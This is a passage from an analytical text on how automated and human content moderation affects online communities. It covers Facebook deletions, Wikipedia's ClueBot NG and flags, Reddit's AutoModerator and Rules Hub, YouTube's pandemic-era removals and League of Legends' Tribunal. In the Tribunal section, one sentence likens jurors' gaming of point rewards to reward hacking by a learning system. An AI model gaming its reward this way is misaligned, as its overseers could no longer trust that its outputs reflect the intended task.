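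Thresholds provide a substitute. Suppose a platform deletes comments that score 0.95 or more. A comment at 0.951 is hardly worse than one at 0.949, but only its author suffers a deletion, so comparing what the two authors do next comes close to a randomised trial. Social scientists call this a regression discontinuity design. On a real platform the cut is not clean, because users report some comments below the threshold and other systems exempt some above it. A "fuzzy" version of the design corrects for this:

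effect of deletion = (jump in the outcome at the threshold) / (jump in the share of comments deleted at the threshold).

For example, if the share of comments deleted jumps from 20% to 70% at the threshold, and commenters' average number of later violations falls from 0.25 to 0.20, the effect is −0.05 / 0.50, or −0.10 violations per deletion. This result applies only to comments scored near the threshold, not to a mild comment at 0.60 or an obvious threat at 0.999.

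### What people do after a deletion

Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West applied this method to 412 million comments that 1.3 million adult Facebook users in the United States wrote between June and August 2022. They studied the classifier that enforced Facebook's policy on violence and incitement, the kind of rule that caught the chess player's joke. If a comment's score passed a lower threshold, Facebook hid it from anyone who hadn't chosen to see all comments. If the score also passed a higher threshold, Facebook deleted the comment and warned its author.

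| Group | Outcome | Average just below the threshold | Effect of deletion (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users with no recent violation, next 7 days | Comments and posts | 13 | −4.6 (−6.0 to −3.1) |
| Users with no recent violation, next 7 days | Comments hidden or deleted | 0.23 | −0.12 (−0.15 to −0.08) |
| Threads with up to 20 earlier comments | Further comments | 27.7 | −13.2 (−21.2 to −5.1) |
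| Threads with up to 20 earlier comments | Further comments hidden or deleted | 1.5 | −0.95 (−1.59 to −0.30) |

Deletion roughly halved users' violations in the following week, partly because they wrote less. Their violations per 100 comments fell by roughly a quarter, from about 1.8 to 1.3.

After four weeks, the reduction in violations was still clear, at 0.19 per user, while the estimated loss of comments had shrunk to 2.0. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that deletion deterred people from breaking the rules but not, in the long run, from commenting. A recovery in commenting would strongly favor automated removal, but it is plausible, not established. The uncertainty range for the four-week comment estimate runs from −10.1 to +6.1, which includes the whole of the first week's loss.

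People with one recent violation also lost the right to post for a day. Over four weeks they had 0.28 fewer violations, though this figure combines the effects of the deletion and the suspension.

Deletion also seems to have reduced violations by other people in short threads. Violations still fell by 0.88 when the researchers left out the original author's comments. Facebook gave other users no sign that it had deleted anything, so they can't have learned from the author's punishment. More likely, they had one less provocation to answer. Longer threads showed no clear effect, and neither did hiding comments.

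Since Facebook already hid comments just below the upper threshold, the study compares deletion with hiding. The effect of deletion compared with doing nothing might be larger. However, the study counts only violations that Facebook acted on, so a user who learned to disguise threats would appear to have stopped making them.

### Flags that people act on

Software can also change what human moderators do. On Wikipedia, a tool called RCFilters puts coloured flags beside edits that a machine-learning model classifies as damaging, and human editors decide whether to revert (undo) them. The same screen shows whether the author has an account and a user page (Wikipedia's version of a profile). Editors may use these clues to single out newcomers and people without accounts while overlooking equally bad edits by others.

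In *Effects of Algorithmic Flagging on Fairness*, TeBlunthuis, Hill and Halfaker (2020) tested whether flags reduce this bias by comparing edits just below and just above the flag thresholds in 23 language editions, using data from January 2019 to March 2020. The table gives the modelled average chance of a revert within 48 hours for the English edition.

| Flag | Author | Just below | Just above |
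|---|---|---|---|
| "Maybe damaging" | No account | 13.5% | 19.2% |
| "Maybe damaging" | Account | 4.6% | 14.3% |
| "Likely damaging" | No account | 33.5% | 50.2% |
| "Likely damaging" | Account | 15.5% | 44.5% |
| "Maybe damaging" | Account, no user page | 5.6% | 18.1% |
| "Maybe damaging" | Account and user page | 4.0% | 7.4% |

Edits just above and just below a flagging threshold are about equally good, so where revert rates tripled at a threshold, the flag was the cause. At the "likely damaging" threshold, the flag narrowed the gap in revert rates between people with and without accounts from 18 percentage points to about 6. The gap narrowed because editors reverted more of everyone's work, especially that of account holders.

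Among account holders, the lower flag widened the gap between those with and without a user page from about 2 points to 11. Committed users tend to create a user page early, so not having one suggests that a user is new. The flags therefore seem to have made treatment more equal by one measure and less equal by another.

TeBlunthuis and colleagues also looked for wrongful reverts. Their proxy was a "controversial" revert, one that a third editor later undid. For people without accounts, the "likely damaging" flag reduced the controversial share of reverts from 3.08% to 2.81%, which the researchers take as evidence of fewer false positives. But the number of reverts rose by half, and multiplying that number by the share suggests that controversial reverts rose from about 1.0 to 1.4 per 100 edits. The proxy also misses wrongful reverts that no third editor noticed.

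The model was itself biased against both groups, especially people without accounts. The researchers couldn't estimate how total reverts changed when Wikipedia introduced the tool, because the number of reverts already varied too much over time.

### Stating the rules in advance

Moderators can also try to prevent violations. *Posting Rules in Science Discussions Prevents Problems & Increases Participation* (Matias, 2016) tested a message at the top of discussions on r/science, Reddit's science forum, which then had 13.5 million subscribers. The message warned that moderators would remove jokes, memes, abuse, off-topic comments and medical advice, and stated that the forum had 1,200 moderators. Over 29 days, software posted the message in a random selection of 2,190 discussions of journal articles. The moderators set up their pages so that they couldn't see which discussions had it.

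The message raised the number of newcomers' comments by 70% on average and the share that followed the rules by 8 percentage points. Without it, a newcomer's comment had a 52.5% chance of following the rules, according to Pacific Standard's *A Simple Way to Reduce Harassment in Online Discussion Groups*.

These two effects have opposite influences on the moderators' workload. For every 100 comments newcomers posted without the message, moderators would remove about 48. With the message, newcomers would post 170 comments and moderators would remove about 67. The volunteers therefore probably had more comments to remove, even though newcomers behaved better on average. The trial also doesn't show whether the message changed anyone's behaviour or attracted different people, because the software could observe only those who commented.

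The effect depended heavily on the setting. In an early analysis, Matias (2016) found that the same message cut newcomers' comments by 65.5% in question-and-answer sessions with prominent scientists. Newcomers with casual questions may have taken the warning to mean they were not welcome.

Warnings can be more specific when they respond to what a person is writing. In *Post Guidance for Online Communities*, Horta Ribeiro, West and colleagues (2024) tested a Reddit feature that checks drafts against patterns a community's moderators choose. For example, if every title must end with a question mark, the feature explains this and blocks the post until the user adds one. The researchers randomly gave or withheld the feature among 97,616 users who began a post in 33 subreddits, and followed each user for 28 days.

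Users with the feature submitted 13% fewer posts, but 5.8% more of their posts were still up after 72 hours. Reddit's rule-based AutoModerator removed 35% fewer of their posts, and other users reported 9% fewer. Removals by human moderators didn't change significantly. Users did not become more active in other ways, though the researchers had hoped they would.

The 33 communities volunteered, so the results may not extend to less interested moderators. The fall in submissions is also ambiguous. Some users presumably abandoned posts that moderators would have removed, but a crude pattern can also block a permitted post. If the author then gives up, the mistake does not appear in the removals or appeals.

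Milder reminders may have no effect. *Disentangling participation in online political discussions with a collective field experiment* (Oswald, Schulz and Lorenz-Spreen, 2025) describes a 2024 experiment that randomly assigned 520 people to six private political communities on Reddit for four weeks. Two of the communities received stricter filter settings and reminders to stay civil. The experiment detected no effect on toxicity or on how evenly people took part.

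Several differences between the experiments may explain why this result appears to conflict with the one from r/science. Toxicity was already very low in the political communities, averaging 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1, so there was little to improve. With only two communities per treatment, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. The reminder was also a request for good behaviour, whereas r/science users were told about removals and who would carry them out. Oswald and colleagues suggest that enforcing the rules might have produced a different result.

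Adding a rule can also change how people feel about moderators. *Reddit Rules and Rulers* (Leibmann, Weld and colleagues, 2025) used archived web pages to follow 67,545 rules in 5,225 subreddits from 2018 to 2023. It measured opinion from members' posts and comments about how their community was run. Opinion improved immediately after a new rule, but the effect usually faded after about six months. Opinion was also more favourable in communities whose rules said what to do rather than what not to do. But moderators chose when to add rules and may have made other changes at the same time, so the new rules may not have caused the improvement. Approval of a rule also does not show that people follow it.

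### Rewarding good behaviour

Reddit users reward one another with upvotes and, until 2023, with a paid award called gold. It is hard to tell whether these rewards improve conduct, because people who receive upvotes tend to be better contributors already. In *Does Positive Reinforcement Work?*, Lambert, Saha and Chandrasekharan (2025) addressed this problem using 11 million posts from 2020. They matched authors whose posts scored in their community's top quarter with similar authors whose posts scored in the bottom half, then compared how much each group changed over the next two weeks. This method, called difference-in-differences, would attribute 5 points to the upvotes if the upvoted group's average score rose from 10 to 16 while the other group's rose from 10 to 11.

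Highly upvoted users went on to receive scores 57% higher than expected. They posted 2.2% more per day, and moderators removed 2.6% fewer of their posts per day. All three results are statistically significant because the sample is so large, but the effect on removals was only 0.02 standard deviations, too small for a moderator to notice. The effects on posting and removals were larger for newcomers.

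Matching can't rule out every other explanation. A user who had just discovered what a community likes would receive more upvotes now and later, even if the upvotes had no influence. Popular posts may also be less likely to attract a moderator's attention. The researchers could not analyse gold's effect on posting or removals, because recipients and matched users already showed different trends.

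Money had a clearer effect in the experiment by Oswald and colleagues. Paying people $2 for each day they wrote a serious comment made participation more equal, though it didn't reduce toxicity.

Some moderators want to give rewards but struggle to find posts that deserve them. *Mind Your Ps and Qs* (Lambert, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) presents the Positive Queue, a browser extension that helps moderators find and reward such posts. In a user study, five active Reddit moderators liked its tools for finding good posts but were more sceptical of its features for announcing positive norms. The study shows that some moderators might use the extension, but it does not show that rewards would improve their communities.

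The extension's model is also of little use for comments. It predicted with 73.6% accuracy whether a comment would score in the top quarter, but always answering "no" would be right about 75% of the time.

### Trials with language models

Researchers have mostly tested language models on live or recruited groups in gentler roles than enforcement. In an early live trial, Podolak, Łukasik and colleagues posted 753 machine-written replies under hateful tweets about Ukrainian refugees in Poland (*LLM generated responses to mitigate the impact of hate speech*, 2023). The replies reduced engagement by more than 20% for tweets with at least ten views. Lower engagement with hateful tweets is a benefit, but it doesn't show that the people who posted them went on to write fewer.

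*LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (2025) reports two randomised trials from July and December 2024. Recruited strangers spent ten minutes discussing whether health care should use AI, and a bot in some groups introduced arguments that nobody had raised. It widened the range of arguments even when its name identified it as an AI. But the participants had no regulars among them, no old quarrels and no accounts to lose, so the result may not hold in established communities.

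Neither system deleted posts or penalised anyone. For language models that do, the evidence still comes mainly from laboratory tests and companies' own figures.

### When YouTube sent its reviewers home

The pandemic produced a natural experiment. After losing many of its reviewers in March 2020, YouTube relied more on software to remove videos. For violent extremism and child safety, it deliberately accepted lower accuracy rather than limit removals to what the remaining staff could check, which would have kept accuracy high but left more harmful videos up. Removals in those areas more than tripled, according to YouTube.

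| | January–March 2020 | April–June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | about 6 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 166,000 | 325,000 |
| Videos reinstated | 41,000 | 161,000 |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 25% | 50% |

The removal figures come from MyJoyOnline and Neowin's *YouTube removed the most number of videos in a single quarter*, and the appeal and reinstatement counts come from Tubefilter's *YouTube Took Down Most Videos Ever In A Single Quarter*. YouTube said removals had more than doubled, but the rounded removal figures give an increase of about 90%.

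Creators appealed just under 3% of removals in both quarters, but their appeals succeeded more often in the second. Appeals rose by 159,000 between the two quarters and reinstatements rose by 120,000, about three-quarters of the increase in appeals. This is strong evidence that the broader enforcement removed many more permitted videos.

The overall error rate can't be inferred from the 50% reversal rate on appeal. Reinstated videos amount to 1.4% of removals, up from 0.7%, but this excludes wrongful removals that nobody appealed. Applying the 50% rate to all 11.4 million removals would probably overstate the errors, because people with a good case have more reason to appeal. About two-thirds of the removed videos had ten views or fewer, according to Axios' *YouTube removed 11 million videos last quarter using more automation* (2020), and many of their uploaders may not have cared whether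 the videos stayed up.

Automation was also not the only thing that changed. People under lockdown may have uploaded different videos, and no comparable platform kept its reviewers to serve as a control. Compared with the same quarter of 2019, when YouTube removed 9.0 million videos, the increase was only 27%. Earlier appeal figures are less comparable because Google stopped counting appeals against other measures, such as age restrictions, in June 2020, according to its *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes*.

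If automation caused the rise in successful appeals, the rate should have fallen as human reviewers returned to work. YouTube's August 2020 account came too early to show whether it did. YouTube said only that returning reviewers were going to the areas where they would have the most impact. Later quarterly figures need careful reading because creators have 30 days to appeal and Google's *Transparency Report* counts some appeals in the quarter after the removal.

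YouTube's video removals rose sharply while its channel removals stayed roughly level, probably in part because it usually didn't issue a strike when it removed a video without human review.

### Removal, warning and encouragement compared

| Measure | People studied | Rule-breaking | Participation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting a comment | Facebook users with no recent violation, one week | Hidden or deleted comments down about 50% | Comments and posts down about 35% |
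| Displaying the rules | Newcomers to r/science | Share of comments removed down about 17% | Comments up 70% |
| Checking drafts | Users of 33 subreddits | AutoModerator removals down 35% | Submitted posts down 13% |
| Upvotes | Authors in large subreddits, two weeks | Removals per day down 2.6% | Posts per day up 2.2% |

Deletion has the largest effect on rule-breaking in these experiments, but it isn't necessarily the best method. The Facebook users had just written something close to a threat, so they had more room to improve than people whose posts were already popular. A fair comparison would randomly assign warnings and rewards to similar users, and use the threshold method for deletions in the same community.

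The findings also differ on whether penalties drive people away. Facebook users may have resumed commenting within weeks. But earlier research that TeBlunthuis and colleagues review found that newcomers to Wikipedia were less likely to stay after a revert, which may have contributed to the site's long decline in new editors. Regular Facebook users have friends on the site, so they have more reason to return than a newcomer whose first Wikipedia edit is reverted.

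Results on bystanders also conflict. In their review of earlier work for the Post Guidance trial, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that people learn from public explanations of why moderators removed someone else's post. Lambert, Saha and Chandrasekharan interpret the same line of research differently, and report that bystanders did not learn the rules from seeing such explanations.

Nearly all of these studies measure rule-breaking or activity, and few measure how a mistake affects the person wrongly moderated. Controversial reverts and successful appeals help to count mistakes, but they don't show whether that person stopped posting, lost income or left. An average can hide this harm. If 30% of Facebook's deletions near the threshold were wrong, for example, the average loss of 4.6 comments per user could combine a loss of 2 among users who had broken the rules with a loss of nearly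 11 among users who hadn't. Researchers could test for this by having people judge a sample of comments on both sides of the threshold, then estimating the effect of deletion separately for comments that broke the rules and comments that didn't.

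## Automated moderators observed over years on Wikipedia and Reddit

Most of the experiments described so far lasted days or weeks. Wikipedia and Reddit have relied on automated moderators for more than a decade, and outsiders can study much of what those moderators do. Wikipedia's public edit history records the reverts that bots make, and Reddit documents the language volunteers use to write automatic rules. Long records can reveal slow changes, such as a community ceasing to replace the members it loses.

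### How ClueBot NG decides what to revert

ClueBot NG is a program that looks for vandalism on the English Wikipedia and reverts it without waiting for a person. Volunteers built it, and it went through a public trial in November 2010. *This machine kills trolls*, a 2014 article from The Verge, describes how the program scores edits.

The program starts with about 300 numbers that describe the edit. Some come from Bayesian classifiers, which treat words as evidence. If "science" appears in 300 of every 10,000 constructive edits but only 10 of every 10,000 acts of vandalism, finding the word in a new edit multiplies the odds of vandalism by 10/300, or about 0.03. A neural network combines all the numbers into one score, the estimated probability that the edit is vandalism. Before acting, the bot checks whether the author is on a whitelist and whether someone has already reverted the page.

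The developers set the threshold by deciding what share of good edits they were willing to revert by mistake, rather than by weighing the harm from the two kinds of error. To turn the permitted share into a threshold, a developer needs a collection of edits that people have already labelled. The program scores the good ones, and the developer puts the threshold where only the permitted share scores higher. With 20,000 good edits and a limit of 0.1%, the threshold goes just below the 20th highest score. Because only 20 good edits score above the threshold, the true rate of mistaken reverts could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.06% to 0.15%. The threshold then determines what share of vandalism the bot catches.

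The limit during the trial was 0.25%, according to *Bots/Requests for approval/ClueBot NG/Trial 2* (2010), the discussion page on which editors reviewed the bot. The maintainers later settled on 0.1%, at which they say it catches about 40% of vandalism. An older, looser limit caught about 55%. If that was the limit used in the trial, the choice looks like this for an invented batch of 100,000 edits, 5,000 of them vandalism:

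| False positive limit | Vandalism reverted | Good edits reverted | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2,000 | 95 | 95% |
| 0.25% | 2,750 | 238 | 92% |

The looser limit catches 750 more acts of vandalism than the stricter one but also reverts 143 more good edits. The stricter limit is therefore better if a wrongful revert does more than about five times as much harm as an act of vandalism left for a person to find.

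ClueBot NG, a bot that reverts vandalism on Wikipedia, went down four times in the first half of 2011, for days or weeks at a time. Geiger and Halfaker used these outages as natural experiments in *When the Levee Breaks* (2013). Reverts took almost twice as long without the bot, but other editors and tools eventually removed most of the vandalism. So the bot mainly reduced how long readers were exposed to it.

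When the bot reverts an edit, its author gets a message with a link for reporting a mistake. The author can also restore the edit, and the bot is less likely to undo it again because it checks for earlier reverts. A revert is a far milder penalty than a ban, but it can still be discouraging. During the trial, one user described feeling like "prey to a machine" and then facing an arduous appeal. Editors also posted examples of good-faith edits that the bot had undone, and a contributor to the discussion wanted a concise list of false positives, separate from general debate.

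Like appeals, these reports miss people who leave without complaining. Newcomers are also more exposed to mistakes because they are less likely to be on the whitelist.

### Wikipedia's missing newcomers

The number of active editors on the English Wikipedia peaked in 2007 and then fell for years. In *The Rise and Decline of an Open Collaboration System* (2013), Halfaker, Geiger and colleagues traced the fall to newcomers who didn't stay, and argued that Wikipedia's defences against bad edits were partly responsible.

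Researchers had people rate a sample of Wikipedia newcomers by their first edits. The share who seemed to mean well had held roughly steady, so a drop in newcomers' good faith couldn't explain the decline in active editors. But well-meaning newcomers had become more likely to have their edits reverted, and those reverted early on were less likely to keep editing, even after the researchers controlled for edit quality. Over the same period, bots and semi-automated tools did a growing share of the reverting. Huggle, a semi-automated tool, shows a person a queue of suspicious edits and lets them undo each one with a keystroke.

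ClueBot NG can't have started the decline, because it was still on trial more than three years after the peak. Its error rate also seems too low to explain much of what followed. At a rate of 0.1%, a newcomer who makes ten good edits has about a 1% chance of being wrongly reverted by the bot, so Wikipedia would lose about one such newcomer in a hundred even if everyone wrongly reverted left for good. If the rate were ten times higher for newcomers, the loss would be nearly 10%, which would matter a great deal, but we can't tell from an overall limit of 0.1% whether it is that high.

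People working quickly with tools are the more plausible cause. They revert clumsy or unsourced edits as well as vandalism, and a newcomer may find it hard to tell whether an edit was rejected as poor work or as vandalism.

There are several other explanations for the decline. By 2007 Wikipedia already had articles on most of the obvious subjects, which left less easy work for beginners. Halfaker and colleagues also found that its rules had multiplied and become harder for newer editors to change. People whose edits are reverted may also differ from the rest in ways that no rater can see. For example, someone who came only to add a paragraph about their own band would probably have left even without a revert.

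TeBlunthuis, Shaw and Hill (2018) repeated part of the analysis on hundreds of smaller wikis hosted by the company Wikia and again found that rejected newcomers were less likely to stay. That makes it harder to attribute the pattern to something peculiar to Wikipedia, but it doesn't separate the effect of the software from the effect of rejection. To do that, researchers would have needed to randomly assign some newcomers a slower, more personal reviewer while the tools were spreading, which is no longer possible for the editors of 2007.

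Later changes were meant to keep the software while making its use less harsh. In late 2015 the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, announced ORES, a service that scores edits for human editors to check (Techdirt, *Content Moderation Case Studies*). ORES can estimate whether an edit was made in good faith separately from whether it is damaging, so editors can pick out beginners who need help.

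Because a person makes the final decision, editors can use ORES with a low threshold. An example in Wikimedia's *More/better model information and "threshold optimizations"* uses a threshold of 0.148, and 91% of damaging edits score above it. Editors who review everything above that score can skip about 74% of all edits, though many of the edits they read will be fine.

However, the repair depends on how reviewers use the scores, and in the flagging study described earlier, they reverted more edits once a flag appeared. There is better evidence for a simpler remedy, which is to invite new editors to the Teahouse, a friendly help forum on Wikipedia. In a controlled experiment, Morgan and Halfaker (2018) found that invited editors stayed at a higher rate than those who received no invitation.

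### An AutoModerator rule, line by line

Most of Wikipedia's editors never touch ClueBot NG's settings. On Reddit, each community's volunteers write the rules for their own copy of AutoModerator. A moderator created the tool, and Reddit later took it over. If the chess club opened a subreddit and wanted to check posts from new accounts, its rule might look like this:

| Line | What it does |
|---|---|
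| `type: submission` | Applies the rule to posts and not to comments. |
| `author:` | Introduces tests of the account, which follow on indented lines. |
| `account_age: "< 7 days"` | Matches accounts less than a week old. |
| `combined_karma: "< 20"` | Matches accounts with little karma, a running total based on other users' votes across Reddit. |
| `satisfy_any_threshold: true` | Makes either match sufficient. Without this line, an account would have to match both. |
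| `is_contributor: false` | Spares people on the community's list of approved users. |
| `action: filter` | Hides the post and puts it in a queue for a moderator. The alternative `remove` hides it without asking anyone to look. |
| `action_reason: "New or low karma"` | Leaves a note for the moderators. |
| `comment: "A moderator will check your post."` | Replies to the author. |

This rule checks the account's age and karma, not the post's content. It sends a post to the queue if it comes from a ten-year-old account with 3 karma or a two-day-old account with 500. The rule is easy to run and stops many people who open a new account to send spam or get around a ban, but it also stops real beginners because their accounts are new too. If the moderators ignore the queue for a week, posts caught by `filter` stay hidden all that time, just as they would under `remove`.

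Newcomers also can't easily earn karma if most communities set a karma threshold. In a statement quoted by Stuff (2026), Reddit called age and karma thresholds "invisible barriers". It recommends its own Reputation Filter as a more nuanced substitute. The filter checks for signs of spamming across the whole site and sends suspect posts to the queue. Moderators can choose a stricter or looser setting, but the filter relies on a score that they can't work out themselves, unlike the cruder threshold rules, which they can read.

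Some communities are tightening their posting rules. In October 2026 a moderator of r/opensource announced a ban on AI-related projects and new requirements that projects have "subjectively 3+" contributors and posters have accounts at least a year old. Help Net Security's *r/opensource bans AI projects, and solo devs go down with them* (2026) describes a developer whose nine-year-old package contains no AI but no longer qualified because nobody else works on it. People who write to ask for an exception after trying to post receive a permanent ban, which the announcement linked to an estimated 20 such messages a day. Someone caught by mistake therefore has no safe way to report the error.

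#### Keywords and upkeep

AutoModerator's other common use is matching words, and small differences in syntax can greatly change what it matches. A line beginning `body (includes):` finds its terms anywhere in a comment, even inside longer words, whereas `includes-word` matches only whole words. In *Reddit AutoModerator Falsely Removing Positive Comments*, a moderator asks for help with a long `includes` list that was deleting friendly comments. In the same configuration, the rule for posts only reported them and gave the matching word in the report. The rule for comments deleted them and gave only the message "Offensive content detected", so the moderator couldn't tell from the logs which word had triggered a deletion.

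AutoModerator can also act on the number of reports a comment receives, which lets users trigger it on purpose. *DoorDash Spent $5.5 Million To Advertise Their $1 Million Charity Donation* describes a thread on r/nottheonion in which a large number of reports triggered such a rule on many comments.

Jhaver and three colleagues studied the tool by moderating subreddits themselves and interviewing 16 other moderators of popular ones. The drawback, according to MIT Technology Review (2019), was that people still had to correct the tool's mistakes. Someone had to review its removals, restore anything wrongly removed, reply to the affected users and then rewrite the rule. Few volunteers had the skill to rewrite rules. The researchers concluded that moderators needed tools for auditing their rules and a place to share them.

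Moderators surveyed and interviewed for *ModSandbox* (2023) likewise couldn't estimate what a rule would do before they switched it on. Interviews work well for uncovering such problems, but they can't show how common wrongful removals are.

Automated systems remove so much content on Reddit that even a small error rate matters. Reddit reported that moderators removed over 81 million posts and comments between July and December 2025, and attributed 68.6% of those removals, or about 56 million, to automated systems such as AutoModerator. An earlier Reddit report put the automated share at just over 71%. This share doesn't measure accuracy, since wrongful removals by a badly written keyword list also raise it.

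### Rules Hub and the intent of a rule

In August 2026 Reddit announced wider access to Rules Hub, which is meant to eventually take over AutoModerator's enforcement work. Moderators write a rule in ordinary prose, and a language model checks whether a post or comment violates the rule's intent. Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, said AutoModerator was hard to learn and relied on "brittle keyword matching", according to IBTimes UK's *Reddit Unveils AI-Powered Moderation Tools To Help Enforce Rules*.

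Social Media Today reports that moderators choose which rules the system enforces and whether it queues, filters or removes posts that break them. Moderators can first test a rule on old posts and read logs that explain why the system acted, according to Android Authority's *Reddit is letting AI decide when your post breaks the rules* (2026). The chess club could enter its rule against self-promotion, see which of last month's posts the model would have caught, and start by sending matching posts to the queue.

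The preview addresses the difficulty that *ModSandbox* identified, but a small sample leaves the error rates very uncertain, as in the Bluesky audit. Even if the model flags none of 200 permitted posts in the sample, a community with 1,000 permitted posts a week could still have about 15 of them wrongly flagged.

Reddit tested Rules Hub with more than 700 communities before August. The Next Web's *Reddit’s new Rules Hub uses AI to enforce moderation by intent* (2026) reports that AutoModerator's other functions will remain and that Reddit promised not to change existing enforcement until moderators had helped prove that the replacements work.

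#### "Automod is load bearing"

Many moderators were unconvinced. One, quoted in Scott's *Reddit mods*, wrote on r/modnews, Reddit's forum for announcements to moderators, that "Automod is load bearing" and that Rules Hub could enforce only two of their subreddit's eight rules. Another told Reddit to stop fixing things that weren't broken. Reddit's vice-president of community replied that Rules Hub was "not even close" to replacing AutoModerator, though that remained the goal.

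The two sides therefore agree more about the tool's present state than the argument suggests. Reddit itself says that Rules Hub isn't ready to replace existing systems in larger or more complicated communities. They disagree about whether volunteers should plan for a replacement that can't yet do the job. Scott also points to the history behind the distrust, including the fight over Reddit's 2023 charges for access to its data.

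The count of two out of eight rules comes from one moderator of one subreddit, and it measures how many rules the model can handle, not how accurately it enforces them. Those two rules might account for most of the community's removals or hardly any. Not enforcing a rule that the model can't handle is also safer than enforcing it badly.

Reddit's claim about nuance is believable for some rules, such as "No personal attacks", which depends on context that keyword rules handle badly. But many rules need no nuance. A few lines of AutoModerator will correctly enforce a minimum account age or a required title format every time. Other rules have no right answer for any system to find. When users of r/opensource asked how moderators would tell projects written by AI from those that only use it to check for bugs, the moderator replied that there was no "objective" way to apply the policy. A model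 asked to judge the intent of that rule would have to make up its own interpretation.

There is little evidence on accuracy. Reddit's announcements about Rules Hub include no error rates to compare with the laboratory results for other models. For a separate system that enforces Reddit's sitewide rules on hate and violence in English text, the company reports that enforcement actions rose by more than 200% and false positives fell by over 40%, according to a July 2026 post collected in Releasebot's *Reddit Release Notes* (2026). The false positive figure could refer to the number of mistakes, which would be a very large improvement, or to the share of actions that were wrong. In the latter case, three times as many actions at 60% of the old error rate would produce about 1.8 times as many mistakes.

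#### Changes since August

Reddit first opened Rules Hub to recently created communities. From September 9, it extended access to communities with no AutoModerator configuration and moderators who had recently signed up for early access. It also improved the model to cover more rules and warned that some rules that had been off might now be enabled, according to the changelogs that Releasebot reproduces. Reddit said it would contact the affected communities first.

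An AutoModerator rule keeps doing the same thing until a moderator edits it, even if it works badly. Rules Hub requires a new kind of upkeep, because an update to the model can change which posts are removed even when nobody in the community has edited the rules. Moderators would need to repeat their tests after each update, ideally on a fixed set of old posts with agreed answers.

In October Reddit began testing automatic notices to authors whose posts moderators remove by hand without giving a reason. The test excludes AutoModerator's removals. Reddit also plans to end, in March 2027, the remaining public access that volunteers use to run their own bots, so those bots must move to its developer platform. In its announcement, Reddit asks moderators to get in touch if they don't know who maintains a bot their community relies on.

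Observing communities that use Rules Hub won't be enough to establish whether it works better. The first 700 communities tested it with Reddit's help, some of them through moderators on the company's advisory council, and new communities have no earlier record for comparison. If removals fall after a subreddit adopts it, members may be behaving better, the model may be missing more violations, or the people who broke the rules may have left. The automated share of removals wouldn't show which explanation is right.

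Reddit could find out by offering Rules Hub to a random half of the communities that ask for it and making the rest wait three months. Experienced moderators would then judge a sample of posts from both halves, including posts that neither system had flagged, without knowing which system had handled them. The trial should also count how many first-time posters came back, because Wikipedia had been losing newcomers for years before it learned of the problem.

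## Automated enforcement of conduct in online games

Moderators on Reddit or Wikipedia judge what people write, but in an online game the offence may be how someone plays. In League of Legends, made by Riot Games, two teams of five usually compete. A player who wants to ruin a match can deliberately let opponents kill them, which gives the opponents gold and experience. Players call this intentional feeding. The match record shows how often someone died but not why, and a beginner may die just as often.

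Blackburn and Kwak (2014), in *STFU NOOB! Predicting Crowdsourced Decisions on Toxic Behavior in Online Games*, give the usual performance score as

(kills + assists) / (deaths + 1).

A player with two kills, one assist and 20 deaths scores 3/21, or 0.14, whether they were sabotaging the match or were outclassed. A feeder also strengthens the other team, which lowers innocent teammates' scores. A judge therefore needs other evidence, such as chat, damage dealt and behaviour over several matches.

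Complaints from other players are unreliable too. *Exploring Cyberbullying and Other Toxic Behavior in Team Competition Online Games* (Kwak, Blackburn and Han, 2015) found that players reported for feeding or helping the enemy had won fewer than 15% of the matches they were reported in, although the game tries to match teams evenly. Real sabotage does cause losses, but players also look for someone to blame when they lose.

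An account may hold years of purchases, so a player who is wrongly banned can lose money as well as the company of other players. Banning actual offenders may achieve little if they can open a new account for free.

### Riot's Tribunal

In May 2011 Riot began letting experienced players judge others in a system called the Tribunal. A case opened once other players had reported someone hundreds of times over dozens of matches. Jurors saw up to five of those matches, with the names removed, and read the chat logs, scoreboards and complaints. Typically 100 to 150 jurors voted to punish or pardon the player, and the majority decided. Players found guilty could be banned for a week, for several months or permanently.

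At first, Riot paid jurors in Influence Points, a currency for buying characters, but only when their vote matched the majority. Blackburn and Kwak put the rate at 5 points a vote, worth about two cents. A Riot developer quoted by Moobeat (2011), in *Wheres my IP from the Tribunal?*, said that jurors who voted "correctly" would also earn the right to judge more cases, eventually over ten times as many.

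Jurors earned this reward for agreeing with the majority, whether or not the accused had done anything wrong. In the roughly 1.46 million cases that Kwak and colleagues collected in April 2013, juries punished 84% of the accused overall, with rates of 80.9% in North America, 86.0% in Western Europe and 85.0% in South Korea. At the overall rate, someone who voted "punish" every time without reading anything would have earned an average of 4.2 points a case. A conscientious juror who matched the majority 95% of the time would have earned 4.75. The extra 0.55 points, for several minutes of reading, were worth about a fifth of a cent.

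Riot capped the number of cases per day and set a minimum time for each decision. These limits slowed blind voting but did not reduce the reward per case, so people could still engage in reward hacking, as a learning system might. The collected cases include months after the payments stopped, so the punishment rate while Riot was paying may have been somewhat different.

Some jurors do seem to have judged cases only to earn points. In September 2012 Riot announced that most jurors didn't come for the points, but that those who came only for the points tended to be the least accurate (reproduced in Moobeat, 2012, *New Tribunal Features*). Riot ended the payments that month and gave jurors a record of their past verdicts instead. It also planned a public ranking of jurors, but shelved it because some jurors feared revenge from the people they judged.

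Jurors who voted "punish" without reading the case can't have been a majority on every jury, since juries pardoned about 237,000 of the accused. But even a minority could do harm by making pardons harder to get. If 30 of 100 jurors always vote "punish", a pardon requires votes from 51 of the other 70, or 73% of those who read the case.

In an October 2012 announcement, copied by the fan site Surrender at 20 (2012), Riot said that the Tribunal very rarely banned innocent players and more often let toxic ones go, so it had made the Tribunal stricter. Jeffrey Lin, Riot's lead designer of social systems, later said that juries agreed with the company's own staff about 80% of the time and that the staff were less lenient. The 80% figure is limited support for the juries' judgement, because a rule of punishing everybody would have matched the staff more often if the staff would have punished at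 least 84% of the same cases.

Until early 2013, Riot's staff reviewed every case before approving the verdict. They then focused on close votes because they had rarely overturned unanimous ones, according to Surrender at 20 (2013). At the same time, Riot stopped choosing the matches in each case purely at random and began selecting those that were most responsible for the player being brought to trial. Jurors therefore saw stronger evidence of any offence, but a less representative sample of the player's usual behaviour.

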